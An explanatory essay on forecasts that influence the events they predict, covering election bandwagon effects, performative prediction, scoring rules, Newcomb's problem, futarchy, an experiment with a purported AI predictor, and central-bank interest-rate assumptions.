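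Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that the forecaster also has to know how many people will believe her. If half the voters ignore forecasts, the mild bandwagon effect is half as strong, and the correct figure is 47.6% instead of 47.1%. The correct forecast therefore depends on her reputation, and it might exist even if no forecaster ever finds it.

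The forecaster may not even know which way voters will react to her forecast. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, note that researchers disagree about how strong the bandwagon and underdog effects are. Suppose she expects a bandwagon effect and publishes 47.1%, but the voters favour underdogs. The candidate gets 48.9%, so her forecast is off by about 1.7 points. If she had published her private forecast of 48%, she would have been off by only 0.6 points. When the reaction is small and poorly understood, ignoring it can make the forecast more accurate.

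People may also react in ways nobody could have foreseen. Harel imagines a physicist who predicts that an asteroid will hit Earth in 100 days, when no technology could stop it. An engineer reads the prediction and invents a way to stop it. This prediction comes from physics, so the problem isn't confined to the social sciences. But Harel acknowledges that people can be inventive without having read a forecast, so private forecasts are open to the same surprises.

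Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction about markets may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

Palacio-Vera's own model is more encouraging. People in it revise their expectations after each mistake. Some, whom he calls "hermits", do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, while "trackers" copy what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. If there are enough hermits, behaviour settles at a stable level, and a forecaster who can predict that level privately can also predict it publicly, without knowing how many people believe her. If everyone is a tracker and believes the public forecast, it can come true even where no correct private forecast was possible. But people need repeated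 experience to correct their expectations, and voters choose a government much less often than drivers choose a road.

### Learning from published forecasts

Perdomo showed that a forecaster doesn't need to know the reaction function if she can publish many forecasts and see what follows each one. His method is efficient and guarantees calibration if she can randomise her forecasts.

In one version, the forecaster keeps a record of her past errors. To test a number she might publish, she adds up those errors, giving more weight to errors from similar cases and from forecasts close to that number. If the total is positive at one end of the scale and negative at the other, she looks for a number where it is zero and publishes that. Otherwise she publishes 0 or 1, whichever would offset the past errors. After many rounds she has one forecasting rule from each round, and for every new case she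 picks one at random.

The search works for nearly the same reason that the curve had to cross the diagonal. Simon needed the voters' reaction to be continuous, but here only the forecaster's weighted total has to be, and she can choose the weights to make it so. The drawback is that her forecasts pass only tests that also change smoothly with the forecast, so they could still fail a test that treats 0.10 and 0.0999 as entirely different numbers.

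The error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, which Perdomo shows is the best possible rate in general. This is still slow for elections. His general bound requires roughly 630,000 rounds to guarantee with 95% confidence that forecasts match results on average to within one percentage point. Because the bound covers the worst case, far fewer rounds might be enough in practice, but no country holds even a thousand comparable elections. The method is better suited to a school system that predicts which students will drop out, or a hospital that predicts heart disease.

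Even where the method works, it may find bad forecasts. In Perdomo's example, the true chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise, so no single forecast is correct. But a forecaster who switches at random between 50% and slightly above 50% will be calibrated, because the true chance is 51% half the time and just over 49% the other half, which averages about 50%.

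She will also have told people almost nothing. Her average squared error is about 0.25, the worst any forecast could produce in this example. Announcing 0% would have made the event 1% likely, and announcing 100% would have made it 99% likely. Either forecast would have reduced the average squared error to 0.01.

The calibrated forecaster has no reason to change her forecast if she looks only at her own record, because no other forecast would have fitted those events better. Researchers call such a forecast *performatively stable*. She can't tell from her record that a different forecast would have produced different events. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor should also steer events, but the kind of event matters. If the event is a candidate's victory, announcing 0% or 100% practically decides the election, and both forecasts score equally well regardless of which candidate the voters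 prefer.

### Paying a forecaster for accuracy

In the gradual mayor example, a proper scoring rule rewarded the adviser for announcing a number that was not self-consistent. If an election forecaster is paid the same way, we can work out how far her forecast would be from a self-consistent one, and why.

Take a candidate whose chance of winning depends on the published chance p:

f(p) = 0.30 + 0.3(p − 0.30).

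The only self-consistent answer is 0.30. Under the Brier score, the forecaster's average penalty is

f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = 0.21 − 0.12p + 0.4p².

If she announces 30%, the candidate's true chance is 30% and her penalty is 0.210. Her penalty is lowest, at 0.201, when she announces 15%, which reduces the true chance to 25.5%. So she does best by understating the candidate's true chance by more than ten points.

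Moving slightly away from the honest number adds very little to her penalty for inaccuracy, because that penalty grows with the square of the error. But the move also makes the candidate's defeat a little more certain, which lowers her penalty in proportion to the size of the move. A small enough move therefore always lowers her total penalty, unless the forecast has no influence or the honest number is exactly 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues proved something similar for smooth scoring rules in general. If the reaction function is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the forecast with the best expected score will almost never be self-consistent.

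The gap between the announced chance and the true one can still be small. Under the Brier score, it is at most the strength of the forecast's influence times the distance of the announced chance from 50%. In the example, the gap equals this limit, 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105. In a closer race, where the candidate's chance of winning is 0.48 + 0.3(p − 0.5), the forecaster does best by announcing 45%, which makes the true chance 46.5%. She will therefore be fairly accurate if the honest answer is near 50% or the forecast's influence is weak.

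If an event has only two outcomes and the forecast's influence has a known limit, Oesterheld and colleagues can design a different scoring rule that makes the gap as small as they like. But they proved that under every rule with this guarantee, the stakes vary enormously with the probability. The forecaster might gain or lose millions of dollars near one value and only a few cents near another. With three or more outcomes, as in a three-candidate race, no proper rule can make the gap arbitrarily small for every reaction of a given strength. In a simulation with five outcomes and 948 random reaction functions, the average distance between the announced and true probabilities was 0.10.

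A safer approach is to remove the reward for influence, for instance by scoring the forecaster only on forecasts that nobody reads. Oesterheld and colleagues also consider a procedure in which she always publishes the number that would have been right last time. This produces the endless series of corrections described in the argument against public forecasting. With the mild bandwagon effect, her forecast moves from 48% to 47.4% and on toward 47.1%. With the strong underdog effect, each correction would move it further from the correct 49.2%.

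## Newcomb's problem with an adviser

Voters in the election example read the forecast and reacted to it. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor forecasts your choice and acts on the forecast before you choose, without telling you what she predicted. Your choice can't change her prediction but is strong evidence of what it was, and an adviser has to decide whether its answer should take that evidence into account.

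The physicist William Newcomb invented the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An open box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take the closed box alone or take both. Yesterday a predictor who is right 99% of the time guessed what you would do. She put the million in the closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected you to take both.

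For Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), Nozick reviewed the first 148 letters from readers about the problem. Of these readers, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. Philosophers favored taking both boxes, by 292 to 198, in a survey by Bourget and Chalmers cited in Creature and Creator's *Newcomb's Problem*.

### "What will I get if I take one box?"

An adviser who answers by conditioning treats your choice as evidence about the prediction. If you take one box, the predictor probably expected that, so the closed box is probably full. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, gives the sums:

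One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.

Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

An adviser who answers by intervening asks what you would get if someone set your choice and left the boxes as they are. The chance that the closed box is full is then the same whichever choice you make. If that chance is 50%, taking only the closed box is worth $500,000 on average, and taking both is worth $501,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever the chance is.

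The even odds assume that you are equally likely to take one box or both. If the adviser thinks you will take one box with probability r, the chance that the closed box is full is 0.99r + 0.01(1 − r), which is one half only if r is one half. An adviser who intervenes and is 90% sure that you will take one box should give expected payoffs of $892,000 for one box and $893,000 for both. This adviser has to estimate what you will do before answering, while an adviser who conditions needs to know only the predictor's accuracy.

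*Evidential decision theory* is the view that you should choose the option with the best conditional forecast, which here means taking one box as long as the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%. *Causal decision theory* is the view that you should choose the option with the best effects, which means taking both boxes.

The two answers don't contradict each other. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), David Lewis, who would take both boxes, says that one-boxers are persuaded by "if I take one box I will be a millionaire", while two-boxers are persuaded that if they took only one box, they would be $1,000 poorer than they will be after taking both. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates these two kinds of "if" with Nazi Germany. If Germany *did have* nuclear weapons in 1944, something must have stopped Hitler from using them, but if Germany *had had* them, he would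 probably have used them. An adviser could truthfully give both answers about the boxes, as long as the listener knew which question each one answered.

### An adviser who can see into the closed box

Suppose a friend has looked into the closed box and wants you to get as much money as possible. Whether she saw $1,000,000 or nothing, she will advise you to take both boxes, because that gets you $1,000 more than taking only the closed one. You can work out her advice without hearing it, so it seems you should follow it even if you have no such friend.

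This *well-wisher argument* is associated with George Schlesinger, who wrote about the problem in 1974. But Craig (1987), in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*, points out that Nozick had already imagined an onlooker who can see into the box and hopes you will take both. Schlesinger added that a well-wisher always advises what is in your interest, so if taking one box were right, it would be against your interest to do what is in your interest. He concluded that the story must be impossible, and in *The Unpredictability of Some Human Choices* (1977) he rejected the assumption that the predictor has great powers of prediction.

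Craig replies for the one-boxers that the well-wisher has assumed the box would hold the same amount whatever you chose. If she trusts the predictor, she knows what you will do once she sees inside the box, so she has nothing left to hope for. She should be glad that you are about to take one box if she sees the million, and sorry that you are about to take both if she sees nothing. This reply works best for Craig's own case, in which the predictor is God and can't be wrong. If the predictor is only 99% accurate, a well-wisher who sees the million can still hope that you will be one of the few people who take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000.

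Another reply is that better-informed advisers can mislead us in general. Schwarz's *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)* discusses an example from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Before a battle, you can spend your money on drink or on armour, which would greatly improve your chances of survival. A time-traveller knows whether you will survive. It seems that armour is a waste of money if you will die and unnecessary if you will live. So the time-traveller would apparently recommend drink either way, yet you should obviously buy the armour.

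Schwarz isn't persuaded. If you hear that you will die and then decide against armour, you should expect to die of a wound that armour could have stopped, so you can't be content with your decision. He suspects people will disagree about this case along the same lines as they do about the boxes. The comparison also seems weak because armour affects whether you survive, while taking the open box doesn't affect what is in the closed one.

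If you really could ask the friend, she should tell you what you would get from each choice. This option-by-option answer doesn't require her to assume anything about what you will do. Conditioning and intervening then give the same result, because once you know what is in the box, your choice is no further evidence about it.

An evidentialist would pay a lot not to hear the adviser. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells considers someone who may look into the closed box for free or pay to choose without looking. An evidentialist who looks will take both boxes whatever he sees, and people who take both usually find the closed box empty. With a 90% predictor, he would pay up to $799,000 to avoid looking. With a 99% predictor, he would pay up to $979,000, the difference between the $990,000 he expects from taking only the closed box and the $11,000 he expects from taking both.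 A causalist would look and then take both boxes as planned.

### An adviser who knows only the statistics

An adviser that has only records of past players can truthfully report that one-boxers averaged $990,000 and two-boxers averaged $11,000. William Bamberger, an economist who wrote to Gardner's column, objected that these are the average payoffs of two groups, not the two payoffs open to any one person.

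Wells makes the same point with a game in which an observer fills the closed box only for people with blue eyes. If blue-eyed players tend to take one box and everyone else tends to take both, the records will look just like those in Newcomb's problem. But a green-eyed player who takes only the closed box gains nothing and gives up $1,000. An adviser who couldn't see the player's eyes might give bad advice by conditioning on the choice alone. The player, who knows his own eye colour, wouldn't make that mistake.

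Wells thinks one-boxers in Newcomb's problem are rich for the same kind of reason. If the predictor works from a brain scan, she rewards people for a feature of their brains, and people with that feature also tend to take one box. An evidentialist can answer that you can't see this feature in a mirror, so your choice is still the best evidence you have about it. Lewis reluctantly called the dispute a standoff. Two-boxers can say that the predictor set the riches aside for irrational people, but one-boxers can consistently deny this. Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, add that each side can taunt the other, since one-boxers can ask two-boxers why they aren't rich and two-boxers can ask one-boxers why they aren't richer.

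The adviser should also check what "99% accurate" means. Suppose 990 of 1,000 past players took both boxes, and the predictor expected everyone to do so. She was right 99% of the time, but all ten one-boxers got nothing. The philosopher Isaac Levi raised a problem of this kind, which Craig discusses. Because a predictor can be right about most players but wrong about most one-boxers, the adviser needs her success rate for one-boxers and two-boxers separately.

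With those rates, the adviser can answer "What do people like me get when they take one box?" with $990,000. That answer assumes you resemble the past players, including in how you decided. If they chose without help and you take one box only because the adviser read you the records, your choice may be much weaker evidence about the brain the predictor scanned yesterday.

### Advice that the predictor foresees

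Now suppose the predictor knows you have an adviser and takes the advice into account. The adviser settled on a rule for what to recommend before the predictor filled the boxes, and the predictor knows the rule. If you always follow advice, you earn $990,000 on average when the rule is to recommend one box and $11,000 when it is to recommend both.

Causalists can accept these figures, because the rule affects what goes into the box. Several people who wrote to Gardner's column made the same distinction. They would try to settle on one box if the predictor made her prediction after they had started thinking about the problem, but would take both if she had already made it. Nozick remarked that those who hoped to settle on one box and then switch at the last minute "gave the predictor too little credit".

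The adviser also needs to know how often you follow its advice. Suppose you follow it 70% of the time and do the opposite otherwise, and the predictor still foresees your actual choice with 99% accuracy. Recommending one box is worth 0.7 × $990,000 + 0.3 × $11,000 = $696,300, and recommending both is worth $304,700. If the predictor instead foresees only the advice and assumes you will follow it, taking both boxes when told to take one earns you an extra $1,000. So the adviser also has to know whether the predictor foresees the recommendation or the choice.

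If the predictor knows that the well-meaning friend will look into the box and tell you what is there, she can expect you to take both boxes, so she will almost always leave that box empty. On average, you would get $979,000 less than with an adviser who keeps quiet about the contents and gets you to take one box. In Wells's game, too, the richest players are those who look, see the million and still leave the $1,000 behind, although he calls their behaviour insane.

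Even an adviser with a good rule will therefore be tempted to break it when the choice comes, because the box is already full and telling you to take both would add $1,000. But if the adviser is the kind that would recommend both at that point, the predictor will have foreseen it and left the box empty. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* mentions a newer family of views, *logical decision theories*, whose supporters reject the choice between the evidential and causal camps. Roughly, they hold that you should choose as if you were determining the result of the reasoning that the predictor has modelled, and so take one box even without an adviser.

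### Death in Damascus

The recommendation to take both boxes has one advantage over other advice, which is that believing it doesn't make it wrong. The open box adds $1,000 whatever your decision reveals about the closed one.

Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought an old story into decision theory in 1978. A man meets Death in the market in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man rides all night to Aleppo and finds Death waiting. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus, because their appointment was in Aleppo.

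Suppose Death predicts where people will be with 99% accuracy and has already chosen his city. The man asks an adviser where to go. The adviser is 90% sure that the man will flee to Aleppo, so there is about an 89% chance that Death is there. The adviser therefore tells him to stay in Damascus. But if the man decides to stay, his decision is evidence that Death expected him to stay, which makes Aleppo look safer. The adviser could change the recommendation, but then Damascus would look safer again.

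The jumpy mayor's forecasts failed because they changed what the town did and so changed the danger. Here the advice changes what the adviser should believe about where Death is, but it doesn't move Death, who may never have heard of the adviser. The adviser can still truthfully say, "Wherever you go, Death will probably be there", but that doesn't help the man choose. If Death can't foresee a coin toss, the man could let a coin decide and have an even chance of living. Nozick ruled this out in Newcomb's problem by having the predictor leave the closed box empty for anyone she expects to choose at random.

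Correcting the advice can even make the listener worse off. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives an example with three boxes, of which you may take one. The amounts depend on which box a very good predictor expected you to take:

| Your choice | She expected red | She expected green | She expected transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

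If all three predictions seem equally likely, red is best on average, so a causalist adviser recommends it. But if you are going to take red, the predictor probably expected red, and green would pay £10 more. If you switch to green, she probably expected green, and the transparent box would pay most. The corrections stop at the transparent box, and you get £100. If you had kept to the adviser's first recommendation, you would probably have got £120.

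*Egan and Agents* discusses a similar case, which the philosopher Andy Egan used against causal decision theory. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without them, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press it, and he very much wants to live. An adviser who thinks Paul is probably not a psychopath would tell him to press it. But if Paul agrees, that is evidence that he is a psychopath and that the advice will kill him. The advice might also weaken this evidence, because an ordinary person might press the button if someone he trusts told him to.

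### When people who choose an option are different

The two answers often differ in real advice, not only in Newcomb's problem. Price imagines that chocolate doesn't cause migraines, but that a bodily state that comes before a migraine makes people want chocolate. Suppose a health app finds that migraines follow 60% of the days on which its users eat chocolate and 10% of the other days. "If you eat chocolate today, your chance of a migraine is 60%" may then be a good forecast, but giving up chocolate wouldn't prevent any migraines.

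Evidentialists have an answer called the *tickle defence*. If the state works by producing a craving, you can feel the craving before you decide. Once you take it into account, eating the chocolate gives you no further evidence about the state, and conditioning gives the same result as intervening. This may work for the person with the craving, but the app has to ask about cravings before it can give the same answer. Price favours one box when the predictor is close to supernatural, but thinks that evidentialists should agree with causalists in more realistic cases.

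Publishing a forecast can help create this problem by affecting who chooses what. Imagine a revision course that has no effect on whether students pass. Half the students are keen and pass 80% of the time, and the rest pass 40% of the time. The college publicly forecasts that 76% of students who take the course will pass and 44% of the others will. In response, 90% of the keen students enrol, but only 10% of the others do. The pass rate among those who enrol is then 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76%, and among those who don't it is 44%, as forecast.

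The announcement is self-consistent, so the college could check it every year and find it correct. A student who asked, "How likely am I to pass if I take the course?" would hear a true statistic and might pay for a course that doesn't help. The college would have to compare equally keen students who did and didn't take the course, or assign places by lottery, to discover that the course is useless.

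### Conditional prediction markets

Critics have raised the same objection to *futarchy*, a form of government the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 2000. Citizens would vote on what they want, such as higher national income, and betting markets would determine which policies would achieve it. For each proposal, traders would bet on the outcome if the government adopts it and if it doesn't. The organisers would cancel bets whose condition isn't met and return the money. Traders would therefore care only about the cases in which the condition holds, so the price would tend toward a forecast of the outcome conditional on the government's decision.

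Suppose a company has two markets, one on its share price if the board fires the chief executive and one on its share price if the board keeps her. Firing her would always add $10 to the price, but the board will fire her only if it discovers a scandal, which would bring the price down from $100 to $50. Traders should then expect $60 if she goes and $100 if she stays. Both prices are accurate, but anyone who treats the difference between them as the effect of firing her will wrongly conclude that it lowers the share price by $40.

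*Futarchy's Fundamental Flaw* (2025), by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, argues that the problem remains even if the board uses no private information and decides by the market prices alone, as a supporter of futarchy can say it should. A bet on a policy counts only if the policy goes ahead, and that depends on what traders have learned by then.

For example, suppose a city will adopt whichever of two projects has the higher price. Project A has a 60% chance of success. Project B is either certain to succeed or certain to fail, with equal probability, and an inspector has an even chance of revealing which before the city acts. Nobody knows when the city will act. If the inspector reports that B will fail, the city won't adopt it, and the traders will get their money back. They can therefore ignore that case, which has a probability of one quarter. In the remaining three quarters, B succeeds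 two times in three, so its price is about 67 cents on the dollar, against 60 cents for A. If the city acts before the inspector reports, it will choose B, even though B then has only a 50% chance of success.

Hanson replied in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that the bias is real but manageable. It arises mainly when decision-makers know something that traders don't, so he would let insiders trade and announce the timing of decisions shortly beforehand. This works in the example. If the city announces that it will act in the next minute, traders stop counting on the inspector, B falls to 50 cents, and the city chooses A. Hanson also suggested rejecting a small share of approved proposals at random, so that traders could price what happens without a policy when its rejection doesn't reflect anyone's judgement.

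Randomising is the most reliable remedy, and Dynomight also recognised its value. But to learn the effects of adopting a policy as well as of rejecting it, a government would sometimes have to adopt one that the market expects to do harm. A city might do that with parking rules, but a government is unlikely to do it with a war. Hanson's other remedies are easier to accept, but they depend on traders knowing nearly everything that affects the decision. The description "minor" seems fair for a company that lets its directors trade and announces when it will decide, but not for a public market on whether a secretive government will change its policy.

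### Experiments with an AI predictor

The theory leaves open what people do when they learn that something has predicted their choice. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested this in four online studies with 1,305 people. In the main game, Box A held $1 and Box B held $3 or nothing. The researchers told participants that an AI had already predicted their choice and had put the $3 in Box B only if it predicted they would take that box alone. In fact, the researchers had set the supposed predictions in advance.

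The first study, with 200 people, compared the supposed AI with a random picker wheel that offered the same payoffs. With the AI, 41% took one box, compared with 26% with the wheel. In the second study, with 601 people, some participants first answered personal questions from a chatbot that acted as the predictor. Of these, 42% took one box, about the same as the 45% of those who were told about the AI but didn't talk to it. With a random generator, only 15.3% took one box. Across both studies, the odds of taking one box were about 3.4 times as high with the AI as with a random device.

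An adviser that tells people it has already predicted their choice therefore shouldn't assume they will choose as they would have otherwise. It is less clear why their choices change. Naito and Shirado think the AI moves people toward evidential reasoning, and a statistical model mixing evidential and causal reasoning fitted the choices slightly better than either alone. But with these payoffs, an evidentialist should take one box only if the AI's accuracy is above two thirds. Participants put it at about 62% on average, which gives one box an expected value of $1.86 and both boxes $2.14. Those who took one box didn't rate the AI as significantly more accurate than those who took both.

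Some one-boxers seem to have misunderstood the game. A few explained that they expected the AI to predict the safe choice, so they did the opposite. If they were right about the prediction, Box B was empty and they got nothing.

Naito and Shirado calculate that the shift toward one box cut earnings by between 10.7% and 42.9%, depending on which choice the AI always predicted. Earnings fell partly because the predictor was fake. With a perfect predictor, people who took one box would have earned $3 and people who took both would have earned $1.

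The third study gave 303 people three imaginary situations. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer you a job, based on a prediction of whether you will interview elsewhere, and you choose whether to attend another interview. Across the three situations, people gave up the extra option, such as the other interview, in 10.6% of cases without a prediction, 26.7% with an AI prediction and 36.6% with a human expert's prediction, so the effect isn't specific to AI. Nobody's money or job was at stake.

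In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the prediction and the result after each. The AI always predicted one box for 100 of them and two boxes for the other 101. The share taking one box stayed about the same in the first group and fell in the second. In the last round, 30.6% of the second group still took one box, twice the share who did so with the random generator in the second study. The comparison is imperfect because participants in the second study played only once and the fourth study had no group with a random generator.

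The AI's overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over the five rounds, although its predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. A simpler description is that people who kept finding Box B empty learned to take the dollar as well, which made "both boxes" a better prediction. Participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy stayed at about 58%. Naito and Shirado acknowledge that the simple game leaves out social norms and dealings with other people. They suspect that an AI with a proven record of predicting people would have a stronger effect, but they haven't tested one.

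## Central bank forecasts and the interest rate they assume

Most central banks try to keep inflation near a target, often 2%, by changing a short-term interest rate. A higher rate discourages borrowing and spending, which lowers inflation, but much of the effect can take a year or more to appear. The committee that sets the rate therefore needs a forecast of inflation two or three years ahead. To prepare it, the bank's staff have to assume what rates the committee will set over that period. They can't ask, because the members want to see the forecast before they decide.

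Suppose the staff of an invented central bank expect inflation in two years to be

2.6 − 0.5(i − 4) percent,

where i is the average interest rate until then. The rate is now 4% and the inflation target is 2%. If the staff assume that the rate will stay at 4%, they forecast inflation of 2.6%. If financial markets expect the rate to average 5% and the staff adopt that figure, they forecast 2.1%. If they assume that the committee will hit its target, they forecast 2.0%, and the committee needs a rate of 5.2%.

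The staff hold the same view of the economy in all three cases, but a newspaper could report the first forecast as a clear overshoot and the last as a complete success.

### Four practices

In a *constant-rate forecast*, the staff assume that the interest rate will not change. *The Interest Rate Conditioning Assumption* (Goodhart, 2009) says that most central banks began this way. An earlier discussion paper with the same title lists Sweden and, most of the time, the United States among them. The Bank of England also assumed a constant rate from the end of 1992 until May 2004.

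In a *market-path forecast*, the staff take the future rate from the prices of financial contracts that depend on it. The Bank of England changed to this method in August 2004, and the European Central Bank's staff also use it. Goodhart links the shift to 2004 to 2006, when many central banks planned to raise rates gradually and assuming a constant rate would have contradicted their plans.

In an *own-path forecast*, the bank publishes the path of interest rates it expects to set and uses that path to forecast the economy. New Zealand's central bank started doing this in 1997, followed by Norway's in 2005 and Sweden's Riksbank in 2007. The Bank of Canada's staff also work out a path, based on how Canadian policymakers have behaved, but the bank doesn't publish it.

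The US Federal Reserve publishes *appropriate-policy forecasts*. Each participant in its rate-setting meetings anonymously projects growth, unemployment and inflation, assuming the Fed follows the policy that participant considers appropriate. The Fed has published these projections since 2007 and has included the interest rates they assume since 2012, in a chart known as the dot plot. Its staff make a separate forecast, which stays secret for about five years.

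The constant-rate and market-path methods both use the fixed-policy assumption, because the rate in the forecast doesn't respond to the forecast. Staff at the Bank of Canada instead estimate the committee's response policy from its record. A bank that publishes its own rate path usually comes close to the best-response assumption, because it chooses a path whose results it likes.

### Why a successful committee always gets 2.0

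Consider three economies that differ only in what inflation would be if the rate stayed at 4%:

| Inflation at a constant 4% rate | Rate needed to hit the target | Forecast if the committee hits it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| 2.6% | 5.2% | 2.0% |
| 3.5% | 7.0% | 2.0% |

A committee that saw only the last column couldn't tell which economy needs a rate cut and which needs a steep rise. It might reasonably leave the rate at 4%, and inflation in the third economy would then be 3.5%. The forecast of 2.0% comes true only if the committee acts on information that the forecast doesn't contain.

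A central bank that assumes it will meet its inflation target has to publish the interest rate along with the inflation forecast, because the warning is in the interest rate (the middle column). The central banks of New Zealand, Norway and Sweden do this. In practice, committees take time to bring inflation back to target, so their forecasts usually show a miss in the first year or two.

The Bank of England built a similar assumption into COMPASS, its main economic model. In the model, the central bank reacts to every deviation from the 2% inflation target and the public fully trusts it to succeed, so inflation eventually returns to 2% after any shock. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) recommended replacing or thoroughly rebuilding COMPASS, and no longer assuming that the public's long-term expectations will stay near the target.

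Leaving out the committee's response causes a different error. If the staff study a jump in energy prices and hold the rate fixed, they overstate the damage, because the committee would adjust the rate in response. Bernanke thinks such exercises are still informative, but that they should ideally include a response. The staff could base it on the committee's past behaviour, a simple rule or a calculation of the best policy.

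### Objections to a constant rate

The main objection to forecasts that assume a constant rate is that often nobody expects the rate to stay constant, for example when the committee has spent months hinting at increases.

It can also clash with the other prices in the forecast. Suppose that 0.2 of the 0.5 points in the formula comes from mortgage rates and the exchange rate, which already reflect the market's expectation of 5%. If the staff assume a 4% policy rate but use today's mortgage and exchange rates, they get 2.6 − 0.2 = 2.4%, which is wrong for both 4% and 5%. If the committee stayed at 4%, mortgages would become cheaper, the currency would fall, and inflation would reach 2.6%. The staff could adjust those prices too, but their forecast would then use an exchange rate that differs from the actual one.

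Defenders can reply that an implausible assumption is useful if everyone understands it. The committee can see from the 2.6% forecast that doing nothing isn't good enough, and publishing it commits nobody to anything. Bernanke found a constant-rate forecast most useful when holding the rate is a realistic option. If the bank publishes it beside the market-path forecast, readers can also see how much effect the bank thinks interest rates have. In the example, one extra percentage point on the rate lowers the forecast from 2.6% to 2.1%, so a reader can recover the 0.5 in the formula.

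The choice may matter little for accuracy. Bernanke cites a study by Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld that found the Bank of England's constant-rate and market-path forecasts about equally accurate up to 2010. He answers that the study is somewhat dated, and that a published forecast should in any case reflect policymakers' current views.

A forecast's accuracy is also hard to judge when it depends on an assumption. If the staff forecast 2.6% inflation at a constant 4% interest rate and the committee raises the rate to 5.2%, inflation of 2.0% doesn't show that the staff were wrong. To check the forecast, they have to put the actual rate into the formula and see whether they get 2.0%. *Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the Bank of England did this for its largest recent miss, the inflation peak of late 2022. Much of the error came from energy prices after Russia's invasion of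 Ukraine and from other global factors. Alan Taylor, who sits on the Bank's rate-setting committee, compares blaming the forecasters for that error to grading "this week's homework using last week's answer key".

### Circular forecasts

If the central bank uses market expectations, it draws on traders who have money at stake and may know things it doesn't, and the committee avoids taking a public position on future rates. But traders are largely guessing what the committee will do, so a committee that relies on them may just be getting its own views back.

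Ben Bernanke and Michael Woodford analysed this problem in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (1997). They imagined a central bank that sets its interest rate using private inflation forecasts.

Suppose traders know that a 4% rate would lead to 2.6% inflation, but the bank doesn't. If the traders trust the bank to hit its 2% target, they forecast 2.0%. The bank sees that forecast, learns nothing about the coming inflation and leaves the rate at 4%. Inflation is then 2.6%, so the forecast was wrong. But if the traders forecast 2.6%, the bank will raise the rate, and that forecast will be wrong too. Bernanke and Woodford showed that when a bank strictly targets private forecasts, there is typically no set of expectations that turns out to be correct.

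A less strict rule avoids the contradiction. Suppose the bank starts from a rate of 4% and adds ten percentage points for each point by which traders' inflation forecast exceeds 2%. If traders forecast 2.1%, the bank sets a rate of 5%, and inflation is 2.1%, as they forecast. The bank can get closer to its target only by reacting more strongly. If it adds 100 points for each point, traders forecast about 2.01%. But if a survey then overstated their forecast by a tenth of a point, the bank would raise the rate by an extra ten points.

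Bernanke and Woodford also found that rules based on forecasts can easily allow several outcomes, each of which comes true if people expect it. The simplest example is a bank that always sets the rate traders expect. If they expect 3%, the bank sets 3% and inflation is 3.1%, and if they expect 7%, it sets 7% and inflation is 1.1%. Traders are right about the rate in both cases, but nothing steers inflation toward 2%. Bernanke and Woodford concluded that private forecasts may contain useful information, but that a central bank ultimately needs its own model of the economy.

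The Bank of England avoids the worst of this problem because it forecasts inflation with its own models and uses market prices only for some inputs, such as the future paths of interest rates and energy prices. But traders can still interpret its forecasts in a way that makes them out of date. If the Bank forecasts inflation of 2.1% on a market path of 5%, traders can infer that the committee probably considers 5% slightly too low. If they know the formula, they can work out that it wants 5.2%. Once they start to expect 5.2%, the forecast is out of date because it assumed 5%. Taylor calls this "a convoluted fixed-point problem".

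The committee knew that traders read its forecasts this way. Taylor says that when the market path took forecast inflation too far from 2%, the committee sometimes had to make quite large judgemental adjustments to send the right signal. Those published forecasts were partly messages to traders. Bernanke adds that the signal has become harder to read over the past decade, because larger shocks have led the committee to accept a slower return to 2%. A forecast of 2.1% might mean the market path is too low, or only that the committee is being patient.

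Market prices include *risk premia*, the extra return that investors demand for bearing the risk that rates will move against them, so they aren't pure forecasts either. According to Taylor, the market path has predicted interest rates very poorly in Britain and the United States for at least 20 years. He thinks it recently made the Bank's forecasts assume too high a rate. With rates that high, inflation should have fallen below 2%, so a forecast close to 2% implied a recovery in demand that never came. From February 2025 to February 2026, the Bank repeatedly lowered its inflation forecasts and raised its unemployment estimates. Taylor attributes only part of these revisions to the assumed path.

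He also concedes to the method's defenders that a good inflation forecast should take risk premia into account, because they raise the cost of borrowing. The mistake is to describe the resulting path as the rate the committee is expected to set.

### Publishing the bank's own path

A central bank that publishes its own interest rate path doesn't have to base its forecast on the path markets expect. The usual worry is that people will treat the published path as a promise. If the bank publishes a rate of 5.2%, a family may fix its mortgage because of it. If the outlook then improves so that 4.4% is enough, the committee must either set the wrong rate or appear to break its promise.

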